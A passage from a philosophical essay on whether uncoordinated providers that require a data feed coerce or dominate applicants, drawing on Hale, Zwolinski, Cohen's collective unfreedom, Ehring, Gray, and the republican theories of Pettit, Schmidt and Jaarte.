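Hale then considers a man who owns nothing and refuses to work for anyone. He has to eat, but all the food belongs to somebody, and the law forbids him to take it. To grow his own he would need land, and to make goods to sell he would need equipment, but these have owners too. Property law blocks each option unless an owner consents, and owners usually consent only if he works for them. Hale concludes that this law coerces people into factory work.

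Hale thought that workers and customers coerce too, not only owners. Workers can withhold their labour, a power that does not come from the law, and customers can withhold their money with the law's help. When an employer pays his workers more than they need to stay alive because he fears that they will leave, Hale says that they have coerced him. "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," he wrote. In his view, putting officials or a union in charge of a factory would change who imposes the constraint but would not reduce the amount of it.

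Hale also argued against moralised definitions of coercion. If coercion requires a threat to break a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and there is no point in asking whether a particular system allows it. If it requires a threat to break a moral duty, then we have to decide that a form of pressure is wrong before we can call it coercive, so we can't go on to condemn it because it is coercive. Hale therefore insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. This sense of the word is far wider than the standard one.

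In Hale's sense, all 200 providers coerce the applicants, and the applicants can coerce the providers too. Because there is exactly one place per person, anyone who holds out leaves a place empty. But her provider loses only one of its 50 customers, while she loses the whole service. If all the customers of one provider held out together, they would have far more power over it. Hale's account is useful here because it considers how much power each side has over the other, which we would miss if we asked only whether anyone violated a right.

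### Does refusing to donate a kidney coerce the patient?

Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends markets, thinks Hale's argument proves too much. *Are Markets Coercive?* (Zwolinski 2026), a summary of a journal article of the same name, gives the example of a patient who will die without a kidney. The state stops the patient from taking a stranger's kidney, just as it stops a hungry man from taking a loaf of bread. The stranger could lift the ban by agreeing to donate, but refuses. If the baker coerces the hungry man by keeping his bread, then the stranger coerces the patient by keeping his own kidney.

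Hale could accept this. He already thought that workers coerce their employers by withholding labour, and he did not think this made it wrong. The conclusion is absurd only if saying that someone coerces accuses them of wrongdoing. Zwolinski's second objection is harder to escape. "If coercion is everywhere, it cannot pick out the arrangements worth criticizing," he writes. People who complain that the economy coerces them mean that something about their situation is worse than usual. If the word also covers a five-cent purchase of peanuts, it does not express their complaint.

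He finds the opposite fault in the rights-based answer, which makes voluntary exchange non-coercive by definition. That answer persuades only people who already accept the libertarian view of rights. It also cannot explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither involves coercion under this definition. Nozick could prefer competition for other reasons, such as lower prices, but he could not say that people who face a monopolist are under more coercive pressure.

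Zwolinski's alternative has two stages. We first identify coercion without making any moral judgment, as Hale did, by asking whether people use power backed by institutions to restrict someone's options. We then ask how much the coercion matters morally, which is a question of degree. Zwolinski thinks it matters less when people have more alternatives, when the arrangement protects their vital interests and when power is dispersed among many hands. He counts company towns, markets with only one buyer and bad-faith mandatory arbitration as serious cases, but a competitive market with a decent safety net often isn't one. He regards this as a better defence of markets than the libertarian one because people with other views of rights could accept its reasons.

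A reader commenting on the post points out a gap in the first stage. A bandit who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim even though every institution opposes him, so coercion does not always depend on power backed by institutions. The reader is right, but this doesn't change the applicants' case, because the law does back the providers' power to exclude them. The reader also distinguishes how coercive something is from how important the coercion is, which is useful because people can have no choice at all about something trivial.

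### The same market for clubs and for homes

Suppose first that the service is a luxury, and that the 200 providers are private sports clubs. Only 1% of the places come without the feed, but everyone can decide not to join a club. Any number of people can do this at once without making it harder for the rest. No vital interest depends on membership. The feed may threaten people's privacy, but they can protect it by staying out. Ownership is widely dispersed. There is still coercion in Zwolinski's sense, since the law backs each club's right to turn people away, but this coercion hardly matters more than the price of the peanuts did.

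Now suppose the service is housing and the providers are landlords with 50 flats each. Staying out then means leaving the area, sleeping on a relative's sofa or having no home. Few people could reasonably be expected to accept that, so the shortage of flats without the feed becomes much more serious. Shelter is a vital interest, and a tenant who needs it cannot protect her privacy by refusing. The feed is also likely to be more intrusive because it comes from where she sleeps. This market is almost as bad as a company town on alternatives and vital interests.

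The rental market does very well on dispersal of power, since each landlord owns 0.5% of the flats. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the owners' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and a number near 0 for a market of many small sellers. The total here is 50. If one company bought all 198 landlords that require the feed, the total would rise to about 9,800, but the terms on offer would be the same.

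Zwolinski's summary does not explain how to weigh the three factors when they conflict, and in most of his examples they agree. They usually do, because a market with more sellers tends to offer more kinds of terms, but the 200 landlords offer only two kinds. Dispersed ownership normally gives people a choice of terms and protects them from the will of any single owner. The tenants get almost none of the first benefit, but they do get the second, since no landlord can shut someone he dislikes out of the whole market. It seems right to credit the landlords only for the second benefit, which makes the housing case somewhat milder than a company town but still serious.

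This verdict could also change depending on whether there is a safety net and how many people object to the feed. If the city offered a decent flat without a feed to everyone who wanted one, the tenants would have an acceptable alternative, and their case would be much closer to that of the clubs. If only 80 of the 10,000 object to the feed, and they get the flats without it, none of them has to accept it. If 3,000 object, at least 2,900 of them have to accept it or go without a home. The 200 landlords behave the same way in both cases, and perhaps none of them knows which case it is in.

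One could object that the word "coercion" adds nothing to these verdicts, because a flood that destroyed most of the flats would also leave people with few alternatives and endanger a vital interest. Colburn considers a similar objection to Olsaretti, that we might settle the moral question just by asking what burdens we can reasonably expect people to bear. He answers that people's reasons for acting also matter. Zwolinski's test allows a different answer. A flood fails the first stage because nobody is using institutional power to restrict anyone's options. The landlords' case passes it, and people can ask for a justification of rules that others made and enforce.

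It is less clear who owes them this justification. The owner of a company town could justify the terms or change them, but one landlord among the 198 could change them only for his own tenants. The test assesses the whole market, so it can find a serious problem there even if no single landlord has done anything seriously wrong.

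## Can a group be unfree when each member is free?

The remaining reason to deny that anyone coerces the applicants is that each of them could find a way out. Defenders of capitalism have often said this about workers, and G. A. Cohen thought they had a good point. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), he argued that most individual workers are not forced to sell their labour, but that workers as a class are unfree. These claims seem to contradict each other, but if they don't, the 100 places without the feed may show that each applicant is free without showing that the applicants are free as a group.

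### The shopkeepers and the locked room

Cohen argued that workers are forced to take a job if they have no acceptable alternative, as when they could otherwise only beg or starve. But he pointed out that some workers did have a better alternative. Immigrants who arrived in Britain without money or connections had saved out of their wages, borrowed the rest and bought small shops. They made a living by working very long hours, whereas the previous owners had closed early. Cohen set aside differences in confidence or education between workers because Marx's claim was about their position in the economy. He thought that most British workers were in the same economic position as these immigrants had been, and concluded that most of them were not forced to sell their labour.

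One could object that the shopkeepers were forced to sell their labour while they were workers, and then stopped being workers. Cohen replied that a complete statement about force or freedom specifies both when the person is forced and when she has to act. For example, I can be free today to go to a concert tomorrow. Marx's claim is that a worker is forced now to go on selling his labour for a considerable time, and this is false of someone who can take steps now to get out later. Likewise, an applicant who accepts the feed today because it is the quickest way to get the service is not forced to keep sharing her data if she can easily move to one of the other two providers next month.

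A more serious objection is that only a few workers could ever become shopkeepers. Capitalism needs a large number of people who work for wages, so there can't be a shop for everyone. Cohen accepted this but used an example to argue that it doesn't mean any particular worker is forced to work for wages.

Ten people are in a room with a locked door. A single heavy key lies on the floor, closer to some of them than to others. Any of them could, with effort, pick up the key, open the door and leave. But a jailer has installed a device that lets one person through and then shuts the door for good, so at least nine people must stay in the room.

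Suppose that nobody tries to leave, perhaps because they like the room, or are lazy, or wrongly believe that the others would get in the way. Each of the ten is then free to leave, because none of the other nine is going for the key and none of them would stop her if she went for it. Even so, at least nine of the ten have to stay.

In a second version there are two doors and two keys, and one person leaves. Eight of the nine people still in the room have to stay, but each of the nine is free to go, because nobody is trying to use the remaining key. Cohen thought British workers were in a similar position. There were few ways out of the working class, but even fewer people were trying to use them.

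### What collective unfreedom is

The room also supports a less comfortable conclusion. Each person is free to leave only on condition that the others do not use the same freedom, and their freedom depends on the same condition. As soon as one of them leaves, the other nine lose it. Cohen says that although each is individually free, together they suffer from collective unfreedom. He defines it as follows:

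- A group is collectively unfree to do something, A, if and only if it is impossible for all its members to do A.
- The group's unfreedom is greater the smaller the ratio of the largest number who could do A to the number of people in the group.
- A person shares in a collective unfreedom if and only if she belongs to a set of *n* people that meets two conditions. No more than *m* of them, where *m* is smaller than *n*, are free to do A when we take them together. And whichever *m* of them did A, each of the others would then be individually unfree to do it.

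In the locked room, *n* is 10 and *m* is 1, so the ratio is 0.1. With the second key it is 0.2.

Cohen borrowed a pair of terms from medieval logic to show that his two claims are consistent. *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism* explains that the people in the room are free to leave *in sensu diviso*, when we consider them one at a time, but not *in sensu composito*, when we consider them together. Similarly, any ticket in a raffle could win, but they could not all win together.

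Cohen argues that the people in the room are unfree as a group even if none of them wants to leave. He asks us to imagine that they stay out of solidarity, because none of them wants to escape unless everyone can, and that they demand their freedom from the jailer. The jailer could hardly reply that they already have it, even though each of them could walk out. Their solidarity makes the unfreedom easy to notice, but it would be absurd to think that solidarity created it, so they must also have been unfree when they stayed out of laziness. By the same reasoning, Cohen calls the working class "an imprisoned class" even if every worker could leave it.

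In the constructed example, the action is to get the service without sharing one's data. There are 10,000 people and 100 places without the feed, so the ratio is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. The applicants as a group have a tenth of the freedom that the people in the locked room have. How free each applicant is depends on how many of the others want the same places:

| People who want a place without the feed | Of these, how many miss out | Could anyone else still avoid the feed? |
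|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Yes, 40 such places are still open |
| 100 | 0 | No, though nobody else wants to |
| 3,000 | 2,900 | No |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | No |

If 60 people want out, everyone is individually free, because the 60 can leave and any one of the other 9,940 could join them. Yet at least 9,900 people have to share their data or go without the service, whatever everyone decides. The ratio is 0.01 in every row because it depends on how many places there are, not on who wants them.

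The solidarity argument is harder to apply to the applicants, because they have no jailer to address, only 198 providers that could each meet their demand for 50 people. This makes it harder for the applicants to know whom to ask, but it does not make them any freer than the prisoners.

### Is each of them really free?

In "Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom" (1985), George Brenkert challenged the first half of the argument, that each worker is individually free because there are spare exits. Cohen restated and defended it in "Are Workers Forced to Sell Their Labor Power?" (1985).

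Cohen's inference itself seems to be right. If I board a half-empty train, I am free to sit down, though I would not be if everyone on the platform had boarded with me. It would be odd to say that I have no seat available because the train might have been full. But the inference works in the locked room partly because Cohen stipulates that everyone there can lift the key. We cannot infer from the number of shops for sale whether a particular worker could buy one, since a shop is no exit for a worker who cannot get a loan. The applicants are more like the people in the room in this respect. Since the two providers take whoever comes first, any applicant can have a place while places remain.

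The applicant's freedom is fragile, however. Suppose that each of the other 9,999 people has the same small chance of wanting a place without the feed, independently of the rest, and that she applies after all of them. If the chance is 0.8%, about 80 of them will want such a place, and the probability that one is left for her is about 98%. If the chance is 1.2%, about 120 will want one, and the probability falls to about 3%. So if four more people in every thousand want such a place, she goes from almost certainly free to almost certainly not free, and she can do nothing about it. Her dependence on the others may be grounds for a complaint about domination, but it does not show that she lacks the option while it is open.

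Douglas Ehring's objection is harder to answer. Ehring thinks that Cohen has not shown that individual workers are unforced, because an exit may be only temporary or too risky. He imagines a prison whose inmates can work hard, save and then spend six months outside. If a prisoner does well outside and also wins a lottery, he is free for good. Otherwise he goes back, and can try again only after another year of especially hard work. Ehring gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the prisoner:

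- Staying in prison is worth 10.
- Permanent release is worth 50, and the chance of it is 5%.
- Failing and going back is worth 5, and the chance of it is 95%.

The average value of trying is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25. That is worse than staying, but we can suppose it is still a tolerable alternative. Even so, it would be strange to say that the prisoner is not forced to be a prisoner. He can get out for half a year at a time, but it is not in his power to get out for good. Ehring thinks the same is true of a worker who can open a small business but will probably have to close it again.

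Ehring credits a referee with a further case, which is about risk alone. Someone can keep a sure 10, or take a gamble that gives 5 with a probability of 80% and 1 with a probability of 20%. If anything below 4 is a disaster, the gamble looks acceptable on average, at 4.2, but has a one in five chance of disaster. The referee thought this too risky to count as a real alternative. That seems right, because a worker who puts all her savings into a shop has to live on what her own shop earns, whatever shops earn on average.

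This is the best criticism of Cohen's first claim. He insisted that Marx's claim concerns a considerable stretch of time, and by that standard a worker whose business fails after six months has hardly escaped. How far this weakens Cohen's claim depends on how often new businesses fail, which no thought experiment can settle. For the applicants, it depends on how long the two providers keep their terms. If the providers could add the feed next year, a customer who chose one of them to avoid it has at best a temporary exit.

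Ehring also concludes that there is no definite answer to whether workers are forced to sell their labour, because freedom and force come in degrees. On his view, we can say only that workers are individually less free than they should be. This goes a little too far. The probabilities of 98% and 3% do differ in degree, and for some cases in between it would be pointless to insist on a yes or a no. But an applicant who can still easily get a place without the feed is plainly not forced to accept it, while an applicant who needs the service and finds no such places left is plainly forced to.

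### Unable or unfree?

Unlike the labour market, the locked room has a jailer. Suppose instead that a rockfall has trapped the ten people in a cave, and the only opening will collapse after one person crawls out. Some philosophers would say that the group is unable to leave but not unfree, because only other people can take away our freedom. If they are right, it is an open question whether workers are collectively unfree or merely unlucky in the way an economy has to be organised.

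Besides pointing to the people behind an economic structure, Cohen gave two other replies, which Ehring summarises. The first is that no one has to be behind the structure, since circumstances can force us to do things. The second accepts the objector's use of the word "unfree" but holds that, even if the workers are not unfree, they all suffer from a regrettable disability.

Cohen can concede this and still keep most of his argument. The people in the cave have a good reason to want a wider opening, whatever we call their condition. The concession isn't needed for the applicants, because their limit of 100 places comes from the providers' policies, not a rockfall. The 200 providers have room for all 10,000 people, and none would have to build anything to admit everyone without the feed.

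### Why only some collective unfreedom matters

In another of Cohen's cases, a hotel with 100 guests offers a trip on a coach with 40 seats, and only 30 guests want to go. By his definition the guests are collectively unfree, with a ratio of 0.4, but it sounds wrong to complain about their lack of freedom.

Cohen thought the definition was right and the guests had no reason to mind. A person who has no wish to do something may still be unfree to do it, and there is no reason why groups should be different. He also noted that we assume the hotel booked one coach because it expected one to be enough, and would have booked more if more guests had wanted to go. If that is true, the guests' unfreedom is merely technical. It would be more than technical if there were only one coach in town.

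The same question arises about the data feed. A defender of the market could say that 100 places are available because about that many people want them, and that if 3,000 people wanted to keep their data, another 58 providers would drop the requirement to attract them. The applicants' unfreedom would then be as harmless as the hotel guests'.

There is reason to doubt that this would happen. If 2,900 people object to the feed but would rather accept it than go without a place, they will take the places on offer, and since there is only one place per person, all 198 providers will be full. A provider's AI agent that tracks only how many places are filled would find no sign that anyone objected. The hotel knows how many guests want to go because they put their names on a list, but an applicant who accepts the feed reluctantly looks the same as one who does not mind it. A provider could find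 out by offering a few places without the feed at a higher price, but it has little reason to do so while every place is taken. So whether the unfreedom is technical depends on what the agents respond to, which the number of places does not determine.

Collective unfreedom can be more than technical and still be unimportant. A city needs only so many bus conductors, so only a tiny share of its inhabitants could become one. Nobody minds, because those who miss out can do something else that is about as good. Cohen concluded that a collective unfreedom matters more the smaller the share of the group that can perform the action and the more important the action is. The workers' case was serious because they had to put themselves under the control of employers for much of their lives.

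The ratio would be 0.01 for both the sports clubs and the flats, so it cannot measure how serious the applicants' situation is. Even for the same service, a fixed ratio can matter more over time. Reiman (1992), in *An Alternative to ‘Distributive’ Marxism*, writes that the normal standard of living works like a ratchet, so that "one year's luxury becomes the next year's necessity". He is writing about wages, but the point holds for anything people come to rely on. A person who could easily do without a mobile phone in 1995 would now have trouble doing without one, so the terms on which she can get one matter more.

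### Gray's objections

The fullest attack on Cohen comes from a defender of capitalism. John Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, thinks that Cohen has run together at least three arguments, which claim that:

1. private property makes workers unfree,
2. workers are collectively unfree,
3. workers are forced to sell their labour.

Gray is right to separate these claims. Someone can accept the second and reject the third, as Cohen did for most individual workers. The claims are also separate in the applicants' case. The law that stops them from using a service without permission restricts their freedom even if no provider wants their data. They are collectively unfree to avoid the feed even if only 60 people object to it. But an individual is forced to accept the feed only if she has no acceptable alternative.

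Gray also points to Jon Elster's remark, which Cohen quoted with approval, that structures of collective unfreedom "pervade social life". This is awkward for Cohen if collective unfreedom is supposed to count against capitalism in particular. We cannot all live on the same quiet street or all be first in the queue, and no reform would change that. But Cohen had not claimed that every such structure is bad, and his answer about the bus conductors applies here too. Gray's point does show that someone who objects to a collective unfreedom has to explain why it is worse than the rest.

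Gray's article also discusses positional goods, which some people can have only if others do not. If being an employer is a good of this kind, it makes no sense to complain that workers cannot all be employers. Cohen could reply that workers can stop working for an employer in other ways, such as by owning a firm jointly with their colleagues. It is less clear that everyone in a modern economy could live this way, so Gray's point has some force against Cohen.

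It has none against the applicants, because a place without the feed is not a positional good. One person's privacy doesn't depend on other people's lack of it, and all 10,000 could have such a place if the providers changed a clause in their contracts. The applicants therefore have a stronger complaint than Cohen's workers, who would need a different kind of economy.

Gray's other argument compares economic systems. He relies on Hayek's view that employees owe their freedom to the existence of many employers and would lose it if the state were the only one. He also quotes Reiman's 1987 concession that state ownership might leave people less able to resist force than capitalism does. If workers under socialism could not leave the state's employment, their ratio would be zero. Cohen wanted to show that socialism would make workers freer, and this comparison is a strong reason to doubt that.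 But it gives no reason to deny that workers are collectively unfree under capitalism.

As a remedy for the applicants, a single public provider would be as dangerous as a single private owner, and it could close even the 100 places without the feed.

### Are the providers unfree too?

The philosophers Hillel Steiner and Jan Narveson argued against Cohen that capitalists are constrained in the same way as workers. If having to sell their labour makes workers unfree, then having to invest their capital makes capitalists unfree too.

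This comparison has two flaws. A capitalist who does not want to invest can usually take a job, whereas a worker without capital cannot choose to live from investments. And Cohen objects to the workers' unfreedom mainly because it puts them under someone else's control, which isn't true of people who have to decide where to put their money.

A provider in the constructed example could make a better version of the objection. Suppose the data bring in money, which its 197 rivals use to improve their service. The provider says that its agent must match them, because it would soon go out of business if it alone gave up the feed. It therefore claims to have no acceptable alternative to requiring the feed, just as the applicants have none to accepting it.

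This may be true of some providers, though the two that manage without the feed are evidence against it. But the two groups differ under Cohen's definition. The applicants are collectively unfree to avoid the feed because at most 100 of them can, although each of them can when 60 people object. The providers are not collectively unfree to drop it, because all 200 could do so together, although each may be unable to do so alone. If they all dropped it at once, no provider would be at a disadvantage, and the reason each of them gave would disappear.

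So the provider's answer may excuse the provider, but it does not justify the feed. A provider that says "I cannot afford to be the only one" concedes that it could afford to drop the feed if many others did too. The answer would be much stronger if the service could not be funded without the data, since then no change of terms would help and all 10,000 people would have to choose between accepting the feed and going without the service. Whether the service could be funded without the data is a question about costs. Two providers get by without the feed, which suggests that it could but does not prove it, because they may have cheaper premises or richer owners.

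### From unfreedom to coercion

Collective unfreedom does not by itself establish that anyone has coerced anyone. Its definition mentions only how many people could do something and how many people there are, not threats, intentions or wrongs. The hotel guests are collectively unfree to take the trip, but the hotel has not coerced them by hiring one coach. Unfreedom and coercion are easy to confuse. Even Ehring, summarizing Cohen, writes that workers in the collective sense "are coerced", although Cohen asked whether they are forced.

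It does not even follow that anyone is forced, since with 60 objectors nobody has to accept the feed against her will. Whether anyone is forced depends on how many people object and what they would lose by going without the service.

Cohen's argument does greatly weaken the reply that each applicant could have gone elsewhere. The reply is true of any one applicant while places remain, but it fails as a defence of the 198 policies because it can never be true of more than 100 people at once.

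A charge of coercion would also require a claim about the agents. On Nozick's account, they would have to have threatened the applicants, and they have not. On a view that gives power more weight than threats, it might be enough to show that the 198 agents together hold some power over the applicants, although no agent holds much of it and none has ever consulted another.

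## Can scattered agents who never coordinate hold power over someone?

Coercion in the standard sense requires a threat, but some philosophers, who call themselves republicans after the Roman republic, object to power over people even when nobody uses it or threatens to. On their view, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will. For example, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could change his mind and take away everything the slave enjoys.

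Philip Pettit, whose version of the theory is the most influential, calls this power domination. Jaarte sets out Pettit's definition in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*. A dominates one of B's choices if A has the capacity to interfere with it in a way that B does not control. A dominates B herself if this capacity extends to her basic liberties, which include voting without fear of retaliation and having whatever a person needs to function in her society, such as food, housing and healthcare.

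The answer depends largely on what counts as control. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt gives the example of a friend who has the power to visit him. He can shut the door, ask her to leave if she stays too long, or rely on the police if she enters while he is on holiday. Because he has this control, she does not dominate him, even though she could disturb his evening.

Pettit insists that a dominator "will always be an agent", which can be a person or an organisation but not a mere system or network. This makes sense because republicans want to secure people against what others may try to do to them. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan 2022) reports that Pettit thinks we would lose sight of this aim if we also counted obstacles that nobody intends, such as the effects of scarcity. Each of the 198 providers is an agent, but none of them can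 make an applicant share her data, because she can apply elsewhere. Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett (not the Adam Lovett who wrote on subordination) regard competitive markets as free of domination for this reason, so on their view nobody dominates the applicants.

### The prisoners' power over one another

Schmidt keeps the requirement that dominators are agents, but he finds domination where Cohen found only collective unfreedom. He compares Cohen's locked room, where one person can leave and thereby shuts the others in for good, with a room that all ten people can leave one after another. Nobody leaves either room. Since every prisoner in both rooms has the option of leaving, the two rooms seem to contain about the same amount of freedom if we simply add up people's options. That can't be right. Cohen's solution was to count the unfreedom of the group as well, but Schmidt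 thinks we can do without it:

1. Other things being equal, someone who is subject to dominating power has less freedom than she would otherwise have.
2. The prisoners in Cohen's room are subject to dominating power, and the prisoners in the other room are not.
3. So each prisoner in Cohen's room has less freedom than a prisoner in the other room.
4. How much freedom there is in a group depends only on how free its members are.
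5. So there is less freedom in Cohen's room.

The first premise is the republican view. Schmidt supports the second with Cohen's room, where anyone who walks out locks in the other nine and so takes away nearly all their freedom. They can neither stop her halfway nor punish her afterwards. Each of them could prevent this by leaving first, but that would also lock in nine people. Schmidt compares this to a woman who could stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him. We would not say that she controls his behaviour, or that she consents to it by not shooting.

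He defends the fourth premise by arguing that freedom is valuable to individuals and that everyone belongs to countless groups. If we count the unfreedom of groups, we have to say which groups matter, and people who share a surname presumably don't. This is a fair challenge to Cohen, who could still reply that a group matters when its members all need the same thing.

The argument does not carry over well to the applicants. In Cohen's room, one person can shut out everybody else, but an applicant who takes one of the 100 places without the feed leaves 99 places open. She has almost no power over anyone until only one place is left. To find serious power among the applicants, we have to consider many of them together, which an argument about individuals was supposed to make unnecessary.

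It also attributes the power to the wrong group, since the applicants' complaint is about the providers. Schmidt sees the same problem with workers, who seem to be dominated more by capitalists than by one another. His separate argument for workers is that in a very unequal society, the people who hand out university places, scholarships and jobs decide largely as they like, so a worker who tries to move up depends on their goodwill. But the providers' AI agents admit anyone who accepts their terms, so an applicant would gain nothing from their goodwill unless it changed the terms.

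### Two chemical plants and a fisherman

Jaarte drops the requirement that a dominator be an agent. In his main example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream of a fisherman, Bart. Each is about to dump waste that would not harm the fish alone, but the two plants' waste would combine into a poison. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will refrain only if he pays the $1,000 a month it would cost to dispose of their waste another way. Bart cannot afford to lose his fishing income and has no legal recourse, so he pays one of them.

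Neither Alice nor Andy can make Bart pay, because he could always pay the other one, but he has to pay one of them. Jaarte calls Alice and Andy a diffuse collective, a set of agents who behave alike but share no goal, plan or organisation. They may not even know of each other.

Jaarte then asks what would change for Bart if the two had planned it together. We might blame them more, but Bart would have the same options and depend just as much on people he cannot control. Republicans object to domination because it damages a person's standing, so that she can no longer, in Pettit's phrase, "walk tall, and look others in the eye". Jaarte argues that Bart's standing suffers equally in both cases, so republicans should object to both. This is a strong argument if standing is what matters. Jaarte allows sceptics to call Bart's situation "quasi-domination" if they want to reserve "domination" for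 agents.

On his definition, an identifiable diffuse collective dominates someone if and only if its members share a behavioural propensity that constitutes uncontrolled interference with her basic liberties. He explains the terms as follows:

- The members share a propensity if each of them, given its own preferences and beliefs, has reason to respond in the same way to the same circumstances. Some may fail to act on it.
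- They are identifiable if what they do falls under a familiar public category, such as pollution. The plants' customers help to keep them in business but are not members.
- The propensity interferes with someone if the members' conduct, or the expectation of it, changes what she can rationally do.
- The interference is uncontrolled if she cannot force enough of the members to take her interests into account. Their power over her must also be greater than hers over them.

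Most of this fits the 198 providers. They all refuse a place to anyone who withholds the feed, and "data collection" is a familiar category. An applicant cannot make enough of them consider her interests, and she has far more to lose from a refusal than the provider does. Her basic liberties are at stake if she is looking for a flat, but not if she wants to join a sports club.

It is harder to say whether the 198 providers interfere with the applicant. Alice's and Andy's demands resemble threats because Bart already makes a living from the river and will lose it if he pays neither of them. An applicant who refuses the feed loses nothing she already had. Hayek's argument also implies that most applicants would be worse off without the 198 providers, whereas Bart would be better off without the two plants.

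Jaarte's definition depends on what people could otherwise do, but he doesn't specify what to compare their situation with. If we compare it with a world without the 198 providers, the providers do not interfere with anyone. If we compare it with a world in which sellers give people what they need on whatever terms suit the buyers, bakers interfere with the hungry by charging for bread. Jaarte might accept this about people who cannot afford bread, but the second comparison would make domination very common.

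A more modest comparison for the applicants keeps the same 200 providers and 10,000 places but removes the clause about data. By this standard, the 198 do interfere. The comparison seems fair if the providers could manage without the feed, but if the data fund the service, the feed is more like the price of bread.

The cases also differ in what one party could do alone. If Andy decided not to dump his waste, Bart would not have to pay anyone, but if one of the 198 providers dropped its demand, nearly all the applicants would still face it. So a single provider has much less power over the outcome than Andy, but the joint power of the 198 is more secure than that of the two plants because it would survive the loss of any one provider.

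### Capital flight

Jaarte developed his theory to explain a political problem in which a newly elected government promises to nationalise major industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen trade unions. Hundreds of investors, without coordinating, signal that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. The loss of investment would cause a recession, so the government gives up its plans.

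By Jaarte's definition, the investors dominate many of the citizens. They share a propensity that people recognise as "capital flight", and nobody can force them to consider those who would lose jobs or tax-funded public services. Their power over people's livelihoods also gives them power over how people vote, just as a landlord has power over a tenant's vote if he threatens to evict her unless she supports his candidate.

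As evidence, Jaarte cites the French government under François Mitterrand, which reversed many of the economic policies it had promised in 1981. He says capital flight played a central role in the reversal. Such cases suggest that governments yield to scattered investors, but whether this is domination depends on the argument about Bart.

The investors are more like the providers than the plants are, because they do harm by withholding something, while the plants poison a river. But the investors take away investment that the country already has, whereas the applicants are newcomers. The cases would be much more alike if the 198 providers imposed the feed on existing customers who had nowhere else to go.

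Investors could object that competition forces them to leave a high-tax country, since a firm that stays may lose its customers to foreign rivals. If a recession would come anyway, perhaps their leaving changes nothing. Jaarte replies that real markets are often less competitive than this, and that capital flight would cause a recession faster than a gradual loss of customers would. He adds that a murderer is still a murderer if somebody else would have killed the victim a second later. The comparison is weak because the murderer's act is enough to kill the victim, while no single investor's departure would cause a recession.

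He is more convincing when he notes that the victims may lack control over interference even if those who interfere have no reasonable alternative. A provider that cannot risk being the only one without the feed may therefore have a good excuse and still belong to a collective that dominates the applicants.

Jaarte also thinks that domination does not require anyone to be blameworthy. Republicans already accept this about single agents. They hold that a gentle giant who lives near an unprotected village dominates the villagers because he could hurt them, even if he never would. The same can be true of a crowd. Suppose people rush out of a building after a fire alarm and trample a wheelchair user, although none of them was careless. Unlike an earthquake, the trampling was an avoidable result of what people did, and Jaarte thinks a just society should try to prevent it and compensate the victim.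 The applicants may therefore be dominated even though no provider did anything wrong, but this leaves open who should put things right.

### Too few dominators, or too many?

*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper about domination at work, discusses two opposite criticisms of accounts like Pettit's, in which the boss is the person who dominates a worker. Some critics think these accounts imply too few dominators, and others think they imply too many.

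Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist, argues that workers are dominated by more than their own bosses. A Roman slave depended on his master, but also on all the citizens who upheld slavery and caught runaways. Similarly, Gourevitch argues, workers have "many masters", namely all the owners who defend the private ownership of land and machines. Others argue that bosses do not dominate their workers, because the market leaves bosses little choice about how they treat them, and that the real power lies with an impersonal system. On this view, a boss is like someone who guards a prisoner only because a kidnapper is holding a gun to the guard's head, and who therefore does not dominate the prisoner.

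The paper rejects both criticisms. It answers Gourevitch that his list of masters has no natural end, since it would have to include a think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets, and even workers who support the property laws. It is simpler to regard all these people as causes. On this view, the system is bad because it drives people into the power of a particular boss.

This answer covers only the half of the applicants' complaint that concerns an applicant's subordination to her provider once she has nowhere else to go, a situation the 198 policies helped create. But she had to accept the feed before she was in anyone's power, and the personal account gives her no grounds to object to that. Jaarte's theory does give her grounds, and it also keeps the list of dominators short by excluding think-tank employees who praise the market but do not collect anyone's data themselves.

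Other theorists place more weight on the social structure. In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis describes structural domination as a relation between a dominator, a person he dominates and a regulator who upholds it. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If he would have done the same to a man, and could just as easily have fallen in himself, he dominates her, but not structurally. The domination becomes structural if somebody pushes women, and only women, into pits. Vrousalis thinks the state is the main regulator under capitalism because it enforces private property.

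He denies that the structure itself dominates anyone. In his view, it is like the roof of a cathedral, which enables the walls to support each other but does not have that power itself. In *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, Hasan (2021) argues instead that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. If so, the applicants would not need to identify an agent who dominates them. But this view has the same problem as Cohen's appeal to the state, since the law does not require any provider to ask for data.

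Vrousalis also argues that people can hold power together without acting together. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Prisoners become guards by squeezing through a few loopholes in their cells, and the guards stay at about 1% of the population although nobody plans this. Everyone could be free if the prison closed, but the guards would be worse off, so each has a reason to maintain discipline and limit the number who get out. The guards have power over the prisoners as a group even if each only looks after himself.

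But a guard who looks after only himself might leave the work to the others. Vrousalis suggests that the guards could monitor and punish one another, and says that exactly how they solve this problem does not matter. It does matter for whether uncoordinated agents can keep their power, because guards who punish each other for slacking are beginning to coordinate. The providers do not face this problem if each profits from its own customers' data whatever the others do.

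In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) poses a dilemma about a mugger with a gun in a park. If it is enough that he could threaten people, he dominates everyone he has noticed, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If he must point the gun, domination is just interference, and republicans have nothing distinctive to object to. Gädeke concludes that a person's power amounts to domination only if social norms and practices sustain it. On her account, the mugger dominates the women in the park if their society tolerates attacks on women, but in a society that treats people as equals and punishes muggers, he dominates nobody, though he is still dangerous.

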